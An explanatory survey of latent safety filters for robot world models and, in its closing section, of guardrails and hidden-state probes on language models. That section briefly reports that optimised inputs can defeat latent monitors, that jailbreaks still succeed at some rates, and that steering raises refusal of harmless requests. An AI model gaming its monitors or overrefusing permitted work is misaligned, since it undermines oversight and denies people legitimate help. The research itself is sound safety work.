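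| Two-legged robot, average distance walked | 0.06 m | 9.15 m | 14.43 m |

The linear controller needs an accurate model of small movements near the balance point. It failed with SIGReg, but the cross-entropy method balanced the pole using the same model, so the latent must have kept some information about the tilt. The encoder also received the position, angle and velocities directly as numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the model distorted the movement near balance, not that it lost the information completely, as in the proof. The two training losses did equally well in the point maze, which has no unstable modes.

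Toso and colleagues also tried their remedy on two frozen image encoders, iBOT and DINOv2, by training a small network on top of each. With iBOT, one version of the linear controller balanced the pole in every trial, but with DINOv2 every version failed. They conclude that action reconstruction cannot recover what a frozen encoder has discarded. That must be true, but the DINOv2 result is weak evidence for it, because the small network received the full state measurements as well as the image features. Another of their measurements suggests a different cause. When the cart and pole moved slightly, the DINOv2 latent moved 22 to 26 times as far as the state, while the iBOT latent moved about as far as the state. A predictor may struggle with jumps as large as DINOv2's.

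The main limitation for a safety filter is that the theorem covers only what the robot's actions can change. For example, reconstructing the pushes on a ball does not require the position of a fixed block. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the planner latent came from a world model trained with this method, and it still did not retain the block's position.

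### Pre-trained vision encoders

Robot recordings are expensive, so many engineers start from an encoder trained on a large collection of photographs or videos. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these encoders as the basis for reachability filters. They either froze the encoder or fine-tuned it (continued training it together with the filter's critic). They also trained one encoder from scratch with the critic.

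The table shows how many time steps per episode the system spent in a failure state, averaged over 50 episodes. Each cell gives the result for the frozen encoder first and the fine-tuned one second. In the first task, a humanoid robot has to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand.

| Encoder | Humanoid robot | Car with two obstacles | Safety Gymnasium car |
|---|---|---|---|
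| DINOv2, summary vector | 1.3 / 0.4 | 5.0 / 0.6 | 49 / 31 |
| DINOv2, all image patches | 3.5 / 4.6 | 9.8 / 2.6 | 58 / 36 |
| VC-1 | 4.8 / 1.7 | 8.9 / 7.3 | 53 / 19 |
| R3M | 1.9 / 0.4 | 8.4 / 7.9 | 73 / 49 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 8.8 / 5.5 | 55 / 20 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.8 | 6.0 | 36 |
| No filter | 5.0 | 8.2 | 61 |

In the task with two obstacles, four of the five frozen encoders led to more violations than using no filter. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The images were the same, so the frozen latents had either lost safety information or stored it in a form the critic could not use.

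Fine-tuning can make the filter more cautious. With the DINOv2 summary vector, the Safety Gymnasium car reached its goal in 44% of episodes before fine-tuning and 26% afterwards, compared with 100% without a filter. Fine-tuning also changes the latents, so the world model's old predictor no longer fits them. Engineers then have to retrain the predictor or have the critic evaluate actions without it.

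How well a classifier recognises failures is a poor basis for choosing an encoder. In the humanoid task, the classifier that used all image patches from the frozen DINOv2 encoder had the output that correlated best with actual collisions (0.77, while no other frozen encoder exceeded 0.52). But the filter that used all the patches allowed almost three times as many violations as the one that used the summary vector. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the patch latent, with about 75,000 numbers, is too large for the critic to learn from.

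### A pan of wax that looks the same at every temperature

In all these tests, the encoder's inputs contained most of what the filter needed. Kim and colleagues instead studied what happens when the sensors do not detect the hazard. For the wax task described in the first section, they recorded 180 lifts of the pan by remote control. They trained one world model on ordinary colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and built a reachability filter on each. The task policy held the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could keep the wax from overheating.

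The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The colour-only model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. In 16-step predictions on held-out recordings, it wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. If a model predicts that lifting the pan is as dangerous as leaving it in place, its predictions give the backup policy no basis for lifting it.

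In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot circle, but the colour image shows burn marks only after it leaves. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The colour-only filter stopped it inside the circle, where it kept heating up but never looked burnt. Its classifier had learned from colour images to recognise burn marks, so the filter prevented the marks but not the overheating.

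### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before deployment. It estimates the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y, which is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label. For a label that is "unsafe" with probability p, it equals −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits. H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after seeing the observation. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives the share of the label's entropy that the observation removes, between 0 and 1.

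Suppose the wax is overheated, and therefore unsafe, in 20 of 100 images, so H(Y) is 0.72 bits. The wax looks melted in 20 images, of which 12 are unsafe, and solid in the other 80, of which 8 are unsafe. The remaining entropy is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.57 bits, so the images remove only 21% of the uncertainty. A classifier that calls melted wax unsafe and solid wax safe is right in 84% of cases, mainly because most images are safe.

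The true probabilities behind H(Y | X) are unknown, so Kim and colleagues train a simple linear classifier on the encoded observation and use its estimated probabilities Q(Y | X) instead. This gives a lower bound:

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X)]

The bound holds because, on average, no estimate can assign a higher log probability to the correct labels than the true probabilities do. The bound gets closer to the true mutual information as the classifier improves. The last column below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases.

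| Observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour image | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Wax, infrared image | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rice, colour image | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

For the wax, the colour camera scores almost as well as the infrared camera on accuracy but much worse on mutual information. Kim and colleagues say that mutual information separates the two cameras more sharply than either accuracy or balanced accuracy. But random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, balanced accuracy is 0.25 for colour and 0.97 for infrared, so it would also have shown the problem.

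A high value is good evidence that the observation contains the information, but a low value is harder to interpret because a linear classifier may miss information that a larger network could use. The wax results also come from only four evaluation recordings. Like the overall miss rate, the measure reveals little about rare hazards.

### An opaque bottle that may contain rice

The table also shows why testing current safety isn't enough. A colour image removes 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice has already spilled, but it can't show in advance whether the opaque bottle from the first section is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. The wax task has an estimation gap instead, because the image doesn't reveal whether the wax is overheated now.

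Researchers trained two world models on 650 pouring and tilting motions, half of them with an empty bottle. One model received only colour images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

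The researchers then calibrated a predictive shield for each model, aiming to let through at most 12% of the spills. Because the colour-only model gave such low probabilities to real spills, its shield had to block every action sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. The threshold for the model with touch was 24%. The table shows how often the robot poured in 50 trials with each bottle.

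| Shield | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both shields came close to the target for spills, but the colour-only shield also stopped 82% of the harmless motions with the empty bottle. Its miss rate and refusal rate add up to 96%, close to the 100% that any filter gets when safe and unsafe cases have the same distribution of latents. With touch, the sum is 54%. Calibration made the colour-only system less dangerous, but its shield could still hardly distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

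### What each remedy can recover

An additional sensor supplies information that the other sensors miss, as the touch sensor did for the bottle, but the model may not make full use of that information. Even with touch, the shield stopped 40% of the harmless motions.

A cheaper option is to use the additional sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 for the ordinary colour-only filter, but its timing was poor. The failure threshold is an infrared brightness of 0.75. The filter that received infrared images intervened at 0.70 on average (standard deviation 0.07), while the filter trained with infrared but running on colour images intervened at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). Most of its lifts were therefore earlier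 than necessary, and given the wide spread, some may have come too late.

The mutual information explains this result. It was 0.15 for the third model's encoder, no better than the 0.22 for ordinary colour-only training. Infrared training taught the model that lifting lowers the risk of overheating, which is true at any temperature, but the colour images still did not show the current temperature. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses information during training that the robot lacks at run time, and reports better safety and task performance than earlier safe reinforcement learning methods. Its approach has the same limit, because training can improve how the robot responds to its observations but cannot add information to them.

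Safety labels help when the observation shows the hazard but the encoder drops it, because they can teach the encoder which details to keep. In the maze, adding labels to the world model's training changed little, while a separate safety encoder kept information about the block. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues let the classifier's training adjust the whole world model, including the encoder, but the colour-only filter still failed because the colour images contained too little information about the temperature. Labels also cover only the hazards people thought to label.

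Memory helps when earlier observations contain information that the current one lacks. For example, Tabbara and colleagues point out that if the robot doesn't measure its velocities, the latent has to combine several images or carry information forward. A short history may not be enough. When Toso and colleagues removed the state measurements from their models that used a frozen iBOT encoder, every controller failed to balance the pole, although the encoder still received two consecutive images.

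The time the wax has spent on the hotplate would be a useful clue to the temperature. The colour-only world model had a memory, but each of the filter's practice runs started from only five recorded steps, or less than two seconds, so the filter had little chance to learn from a longer heating history. Memory can't help with the opaque bottle if the robot never observed anything that depends on its contents.

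The robot could also act to obtain the missing information. It could raise the bottle slightly without tilting it and infer from the load on its motors whether the bottle is full. Suppose the bottle is equally likely to be full or empty, and tilting it has a value of 1 if it is empty and −10 if it is full, because the contents spill. Tilting straight away has an expected value of −4.5, so a cautious robot refuses and gets 0. If weighing the bottle subtracts 0.1 and always shows correctly whether it is full, the robot can weigh it first and tilt it only if it is empty, for an expected value of 0.4.

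To find this plan, a planner has to represent its uncertainty about the bottle and predict how weighing would reduce it. The filters described here evaluate only how safe the predicted latents are, so they do not favour actions that provide useful information and can even discourage them. In the simulated heating task, leaving the hot circle would have cooled the vehicle and revealed its condition, but the colour-only filter kept the vehicle inside because burn marks counted as failure.

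## When a latent certificate holds for the real system

In the simulated heating task, the colour-only filter kept the vehicle in states whose latents looked safe, but the vehicle still overheated. A proof that the filter always keeps the latents safe would not have prevented this, because it would cover only the latents. Guaranteeing anything about the vehicle also requires a proof that connects latents to physical states. Control theorists call this step transferring the certificate.

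### The latent safe set and the margin for model error

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a barrier function on latents keeps the physical system safe under two conditions, one on the encoder and one on the world model.

The condition on the encoder uses the latent safe set, which is what remains of the latent space after removing the encoding of every unsafe physical state. No unsafe state maps to a latent in this set, so a system whose latent is in the set is safe. Removing these latents also excludes any safe state that shares a latent with an unsafe one. For example, if wax at 68 °C and wax at 76 °C share a latent and only one is safe, both are excluded.

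The condition on the world model limits the model's error. Let γ be the largest difference, over all physical states in the region of interest, between how fast the latent actually moves and how fast the model predicts. This is a worst-case error, rather than an average over recordings.

Let B be the latent barrier function. In continuous time, the controller has to choose actions for which the model predicts

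dB/dt ≥ −ρ·B

where the rate ρ limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. In reality B can fall faster than predicted, by at most L·γ, where L is the steepest slope of B. Suppose B has dropped to −m. The inequality then makes the predicted B rise at a rate of at least ρ·m, while model error can pull it down at a rate of at most L·γ. The two balance at m = L·γ/ρ, so a system that starts above −L·γ/ρ never falls below it. Engineers therefore have to design B so that every latent with B ≥ −L·γ/ρ is still in the latent safe set.

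Lutkus and colleagues apply this to two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The state has six numbers, the position and heading of each car. The encoder reduces these to three, the controlled car's heading and its position relative to the other car. An unknown disturbance can change the controlled car's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance minus 5, which has a slope of 1, and ρ is 2. The margin is therefore 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the distance cannot fall below 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars toward each other, but they stayed at least 4.5 units apart and the controlled car reached its goal.

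This hand-designed encoder discards the cars' location on the map, which doesn't affect the distance between them, so no fiber contains both safe and unsafe states. Lutkus and colleagues also used a similar theorem about stability to test a learned encoder on a cart balancing a pole. The model error was only 0.018, but the certificate function was steep (L = 25.6) and shrank by only 15% per step, so the margin was 25.6 × 0.018/0.15, or about 3.1. The largest region they could certify extended to 6.7 on the same scale. They checked the conditions at sample points on a grid and presented the result as an illustration rather than a rigorous proof.

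*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without a learned encoder. It transfers a barrier from a point mass to a full model of a drone, shrinking the safe set by a margin that grows with the mismatch between the two models.

### A positive barrier and a failing system

A small model error does not guarantee that a latent certificate holds for the real system if the encoder drops something that safety depends on. Mootz and colleagues prove this with the two-coordinate system from an earlier section, in which the latent z = x₁ omits x₂. The true safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is zero or more in safe states. Because dx₂/dt = x₂, a positive x₂ grows until the state is unsafe.

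The controller sets the velocity of x₁, so the latent model dz/dt = u is exact. Therefore γ = 0 and the margin for model error is zero. The latent barrier is B = 1 − z. The system starts at x₁ = 0 and the controller applies u = 0, so B stays at 1 and satisfies the barrier inequality for any ρ.

The table compares a run in which x₂ starts at 0 with one in which it starts at 0.01.

| Time | Latent z in both runs | Barrier B in both runs | True safety h, x₂ starts at 0 | True safety h, x₂ starts at 0.01 |
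|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 6 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3.0 |
| 8 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | −28.8 |

This does not contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because the theorem's condition on the encoder fails here. For any x₁, a large enough x₂ makes the state unsafe, so every latent is the encoding of at least one unsafe state and the latent safe set is empty. An engineer who checked only the model error and the barrier inequality would find no problem with either.

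No other barrier function would help. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of the latent that never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state with that latent. Any function of the latent has only one value at z = 0, and the true safety in the second run would eventually fall below it. If that value were −1,000, this would happen after 11.5 seconds.

A monitor that reads latents and actions cannot detect the failure either, since its input is the same in both runs. Changing the controller doesn't help, because any controller that reads only latents applies the same actions in both runs, and the gap between the two values of x₂ keeps growing.

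Mootz and colleagues also give a physical example, a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres to each side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and velocity. In one run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another it starts 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latents and actions are identical in both runs, but the cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds in the first and at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the second.

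### Why all three conditions are needed

The counterexample requires x₂ to be hidden from the latents, unstable, and able to lower the true safety without limit. If any one of these properties is missing, a guarantee may still be possible.

Suppose x₂ slightly changes the velocity of x₁, so that dz/dt = u + c·x₂. A monitor can then calculate x₂ as (dz/dt − u)/c. But if c is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. Mootz and colleagues do not settle how well this calculation works as c approaches zero.

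If x₂ is stable, it stays within a limited range, and engineers can allow for the worst value in that range.

The third property can also be removed while x₂ remains hidden and keeps growing. Suppose the true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂). Since tanh levels off at 1, x₂ can lower the true safety by at most 0.5. This makes 0.5 − z a valid certificate, because it already subtracts that maximum. A controller that keeps x₁ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe without measuring x₂.

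Many physical quantities have a limit of this kind. Wax on a hotplate, for example, cannot get hotter than the hotplate. But a certificate can be too strict to be useful. If x₂ could lower the true safety by up to 5, the controller would have to keep x₁ at or below −4, which would rule out any task that requires x₁ to be between 0 and 1.

### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

To calculate the fiber defect, the largest drop in safety on one fiber, one chooses a reference state x_z for each latent z and compares it with every other reachable state on the fiber:

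D(z) = max [h(x_z) − h(x)] over all reachable x with E(x) = z

States that are safer than the reference state do not increase the defect, and neither do states that the system can never reach. Let D_max be the largest defect over all reachable latents. Mootz and colleagues prove that

h(x(t)) ≥ −(L·γ/ρ + D_max) at all times t

if the latent barrier satisfies its inequality, D_max is finite, the run starts with B ≥ −L·γ/ρ, and B(z) is never higher than the true safety of the reference state x_z. The proof has three steps:

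1. B never falls below −L·γ/ρ, by the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues.
2. The reference state on the current fiber is at least as safe as B indicates.
3. The actual state is on the same fiber, so its true safety is at most D_max lower than that of the reference state.

The bound is zero or negative, so in general it limits how large a violation can be but does not rule one out. To rule out violations, engineers have to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the controller can still satisfy the inequality for this stricter barrier.

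In a stable example from the same paper, the hidden coordinate follows dx₂/dt = x₁ − a·x₂, where a is its decay rate. The true safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂, and x₁ stays at 0.5. The hidden coordinate starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards 0.5/a. When a = 0.8, this limit is 0.625, so x₂ never exceeds its highest starting value of 0.8.

The barrier B = 1 − z is 0.5 throughout. At the reference state, x₂ = 0, the true safety h is also 0.5. The least safe reachable state has x₂ = 0.8 and a true safety of 0.1, so the defect is 0.4. The general bound gives only h ≥ −0.4 because it allows for the barrier falling to zero. Using the barrier's actual value gives h ≥ 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is the lowest true safety that can occur.

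The table shows what happens as the hidden coordinate decays more slowly. The latent model is exact in every row.

| Decay rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | Barrier B | Defect | Guaranteed safety h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

Finding the least safe state on every fiber is rarely practical, so Mootz and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the defect from the dynamics. It uses the range of starting values, the decay rate and the strength of whatever drives the hidden coordinate. For a = 0.8, the bound is about 1.4, while the true defect is 0.4. The bound proves that the defect is finite but is too loose to show that this system is safe.

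### Detectability

Toso and colleagues proved that stabilising a linear system from its latents requires detectability, which means that any part of the state that cannot be inferred from the latents must die away by itself. If a robot carries an opaque bottle, the sloshing inside meets this condition because it dies down, but a lid that slowly works loose does not, because it won't tighten by itself.

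Safety requires less, because hidden coordinates may grow as long as the true safety does not depend on them. Mootz and colleagues call a system that meets this condition safety-detectable. The two cars, for example, can drive any distance across the map without changing their latents, but their safety depends only on the distance between them.

Their main result for linear systems makes these assumptions:

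- The dynamics and the encoder are linear, and the true safety is a linear function of the state plus a constant.
- The controller chooses each action from the current latent, and small changes in the latent cause only small changes in the action.
- The starting states lie in a bounded region, and the part of the state that the latents reveal stays bounded.
- Every hidden part of the state grows or decays exponentially. None of them drifts at constant speed or oscillates forever.

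If such a system is safety-detectable, the defect is finite, and every latent barrier that meets the other conditions of the transfer bound carries over to the real system with a finite margin. No continuous certificate exists if the system is not safety-detectable and its possible starting states include a small ball around a state from which the true safety does not rise without limit.

Engineers can test for safety-detectability before they train a controller or a barrier. They use a standard matrix calculation to find the hidden growing directions, then check whether the true safety depends on any of them. But the calculation requires the matrices of the dynamics and the encoder, and a neural network that encodes camera images has no such matrix. A finite margin can also be too large to be useful, as the table above shows. The linear result doesn't cover the cart with the pole-only encoder,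 because the cart's hidden position can drift at constant speed. For that case, Mootz and colleagues show directly that the cart can move arbitrarily far while its latent stays the same.

### Sixty encoders for a cart and a pole

Mootz and colleagues then tested whether the model error or the defect shows which learned encoders can support a guarantee. They trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, each reducing the state's four numbers to two. The true safety falls from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either end.

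All 60 encoders learned to predict the latent's motion and to imitate an expert controller. The 30 plain encoders learned nothing else, while the 30 safety-trained encoders also had to make the cart's position readable from the latent. A controller reading only the latent then balanced the pole with each encoder. The researchers excluded one plain encoder from the comparison because the cart left the track when the controller used it.

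| | Plain | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the cart position read from the latent | 14 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Model error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Margin for model error, average | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Both groups imitated the expert equally well. Their ranges of model error overlapped widely, and an engineer who compared only those errors would, if anything, have preferred the plain encoders. The ranges of estimated defect did not overlap. A defect of 0.80 corresponds to 1.6 metres of track. For some plain encoders, a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away had almost the same latent.

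A bound is usable if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two margins, because the bound would then guarantee safety in some region. The margins add up to about 1.0, the highest possible value of true safety, for a typical plain encoder and about 0.4 for a typical safety-trained one. The count of 29 also depends on the rate ρ, which the researchers set to 4. At a rate of 1, only 3 of the 30 safety-trained encoders had a usable bound. None of the plain encoders had one at any of the four rates tested.

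Of the 30 plain encoders, 29 kept the cart on the track, so the experiment does not show that plain encoders were more dangerous. It does show that the theorem could not have guaranteed this outcome. The excluded encoder illustrates the risk, because in one run the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier was still at 0.26.

All the margins are estimates from sampled runs, so even the 29 usable bounds are not certificates. The researchers estimated the defect by comparing visited states with similar latents and by searching along fibers for less safe states. They acknowledge that this estimate may be too high or too low. The encoders received the true physical state as input, not camera images. The low defect of the safety-trained encoders is expected, because they learned to preserve the cart's position, the only quantity that determines true safety here. The more informative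 finding is that the model error did not reflect the difference in defect.

### Checking sets of states

Two other methods check whole sets of states instead of single latents. Because a robot knows its own state only approximately, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, represent the possible states as a zonotope, a box-like shape. They pass the zonotope through a neural network to compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. The filter then evaluates each barrier at the worst latent in that set.

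Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone carrying a hanging load through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The set-based filter succeeded in all five scenarios. A filter that checked only the estimated state succeeded in one, or two with a fixed safety margin added. In 4% of the evaluations, the estimated state passed the check but the set around it did not. The uncertainty affected the barrier for vertical clearance 12 times as much as the barrier for the load's swing, so no single margin suited both. However, five scenarios is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues report that their latent model's error, 2.46 at worst, is too large for their theorem to guarantee safety.

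A set-based check doesn't solve the problem of shared latents. In the two-coordinate counterexample, suppose the filter receives x₁ exactly and x₂ to within 0.05. The encoder drops x₂, so the whole set maps to z = 0, where the barrier is 1. Better sensors shrink Wu and colleagues' set, which represents sensor error, but they don't change a fiber, which depends on the encoder.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, account for physical states that share a latent. Such states can lead to different next latents, so the model predicts a set that contains all of them. The method divides the latent space into cells and records which cells the system could move to from each one. A cell counts as unsafe if any unsafe state might map into it. An algorithm then searches for cells from which every possible path reaches the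 goal without passing through an unsafe cell. Every physical state that maps into one of these cells also reaches the goal safely, with a chosen confidence that was at least 99.99% in the experiments.

In the largest test, a simulated robot had to steer around obstacles to a goal using 24 distance readings. The encoder reduced the robot's 26-number state, made up of these readings and its position, to two numbers. The method verified about 48% of the latent space. For the encoder in the counterexample, it would correctly mark every latent as unsafe and verify nothing.

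The four approaches make different assumptions about the encoder:

| Approach | Assumption about the encoder | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Lutkus and colleagues | Some latents have only safe states on their fibers | A limit on the worst model error |
| Mootz and colleagues | Safety varies by a limited amount within each fiber | A limit on the worst model error, and the true safety of all reachable states |
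| Wu and colleagues | Its layers allow a guaranteed enclosure of the output | A state estimate with limited error, and a small model error |
| Reed and colleagues | It is a convex network in which the states sharing a latent form one connected set | Noise-free recordings of the full state, a known reachable region, and smooth dynamics |

The convex design rules out most encoders already in use, and Reed and colleagues note that it also limits what the latent can represent.

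All four approaches give the encoder the physical state or an estimate of it, while most of the filters in earlier sections work from camera images. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work, and the theory of Mootz and colleagues does not yet cover encoders with memory, such as those in Dreamer systems. With a camera, calculating the defect also requires knowing what the camera would show in each state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that both margins depend on the true state, whereas engineers usually have only recordings labelled safe or unsafe.

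## Latent guardrails on language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The action is the choice of the next token, and the latent consists of hidden states, the vectors that the network's layers compute for each token. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so a planner can compute the exact result of each action, which a robot's planner cannot do. It is harder to judge whether the text is harmful, and the guardrails described here use learned networks for that.

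### Searching for an answer within a safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat an answer as a plan. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches for a useful answer whose total safety cost stays within a budget d. A separate network, the cost model, gives each new token a safety cost c. A tracker z holds the remaining budget. It starts at d, and after each token the method updates it:

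z(t+1) = (z(t) − c(t)) / γ

The discount factor γ is 0.999. An answer that uses up its budget receives a very large penalty, however useful it is. The search works as follows:

1. The language model samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. A critic network reads the hidden states and estimates whether any budget will remain at the end and how useful the finished answer will be. Continuations that it expects to exceed the budget receive the penalty.
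3. If every continuation fails, the language model samples again and avoids the tokens it has just tried in the same positions. After two rounds, the search goes on with whatever it has.
4. The search keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to a total of 128 tokens. It then scores the complete answers and returns the best one.

The main theorem concerns a policy that minimises expected task cost when every over-budget answer counts as infinitely costly. If that minimum is finite, the policy stays within the budget almost surely (with probability 1), because any positive probability of an over-budget answer would make the expected cost infinite. This guarantee is stronger than a budget on expected cost because it limits the cost of individual answers and not just their average. A companion theorem shows that the best policy computed from hidden states is also the best policy for the text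 itself.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The hidden states determine the costs and the next hidden states. This is more plausible here than for a robot's compressed latent, because the critic receives stored vectors for every earlier token from every layer.
- Safety costs are never negative. Many of the average costs in the experiments are negative, so the raw scores break this assumption unless the method sets negative scores to zero.
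- For the given prompt, some policy stays within the budget.
- The policy is optimal. A search with 128 samples and a learned critic need not find the optimum, and after two failed rounds it can return an over-budget answer.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on two language models, Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety research, and set a budget of 10. The table shows the share of answers within the budget. All the search methods sampled 128 continuations at a time.

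| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 29% | 76% |
| Beam search with a fixed penalty weight | 50% | 87% |
| Beam search with the budget tracker | 59% | 97% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91% | 100% |

The budget tracker worked better than a fixed penalty weight for both models. But 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget, which is far from "almost surely" staying within it. The search also increased the time per answer from about 1 second to 71 seconds.

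The 100% for Beaver means only that the cost model scored every answer as within the budget. The same cost model guided the search, and no independent judge was used for these figures. As with planners and their world models, the search may therefore favour harmful answers whose cost the model underestimates. A very short answer can also keep the cost low. Another method in the comparison kept 98% of Beaver's answers within the budget, but its usefulness score was close to zero because most of its answers were so short. The theorem covers only the cost model's scores. Whether those scores match actual harm is the specification problem from the section on planning objectives. The study also leaves jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards, to future work.

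### Steering hidden states with barrier functions

InferenceGuard chooses between finished pieces of text. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, instead change the hidden states while the language model is writing. They train a classifier b on hidden states from one layer, with positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones, and use it as a control barrier function. If the current hidden state h(t) has a negative value, the method looks for the smallest correction to the latest movement in latent space. It chooses the movement u that is closest to h(t) − h(t−1) and satisfies

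∇b(h(t))·u + α·b(h(t)) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the slope of the classifier and α sets the strength of the correction. The state h(t−1) + u then replaces h(t). A formula gives u directly, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token. An earlier method that searched for each correction by gradient descent took 191.

Engineers can train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and merge them into one:

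B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κ·b₁) + … + e^(−κ·b_K))

The merged value B is never higher than the lowest individual barrier value, so if B is positive, every individual barrier is positive. For example, with κ = 10 and two barriers at 0.5 and 0.3, B is 0.29. On a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, harmful answers fell from 23% to 5% on average with one barrier and to 0.9% with 14 merged barriers, each trained on a different category of harm.

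Under the theorem, each correction satisfies the inequality for the merged barrier. If the hidden states then move as assumed, safe states stay safe and the violation of an unsafe state shrinks exponentially. This assumption is strong because it treats the hidden state as something the method can move freely, while the network actually computes the next hidden state from the next token and all the text before it. Tran and colleagues therefore claim the property for only one step at a time and check the barrier again at every token. The guaranteed recovery can also be slow. With α = 0.01, the value in their main experiments, a violation takes about 69 tokens to halve.

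In practice the method did much better than that. The table shows results for four language models under nine known types of jailbreak. The training data included the same nine types, but with different harmful requests. Each cell gives the figure without steering, then with it.

| Language model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 0% | 28% / 32% | 74% / 74% |
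| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 0.8% | 20% / 21% | 64% / 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 1.3% | 42% / 43% | 21% / 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 0.7% | 28% / 29% | 25% / 13% |

Steering halved the maths score of Qwen2-1.5B, although the paper describes the models' usefulness as preserved. Stronger corrections reduced usefulness further. At α = 0.1, the same model refused 60% of harmless requests. Inputs optimised against a latent monitor can defeat it, and under such attacks the four steered models still gave harmful answers in 2% to 53% of cases.

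An automated classifier judged these answers, and Tran and colleagues cite the same classifier as a source of training labels. They acknowledge that their guarantee applies to latents, not the generated text, and that it depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended kind of safety.

### Probes that read hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states without changing them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's hidden state x by a fixed list of weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

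score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

If the score is above a threshold, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a more thorough check. To train a probe, engineers run labelled texts through the language model, store the hidden states and fit w and b to the labels, without changing the language model.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

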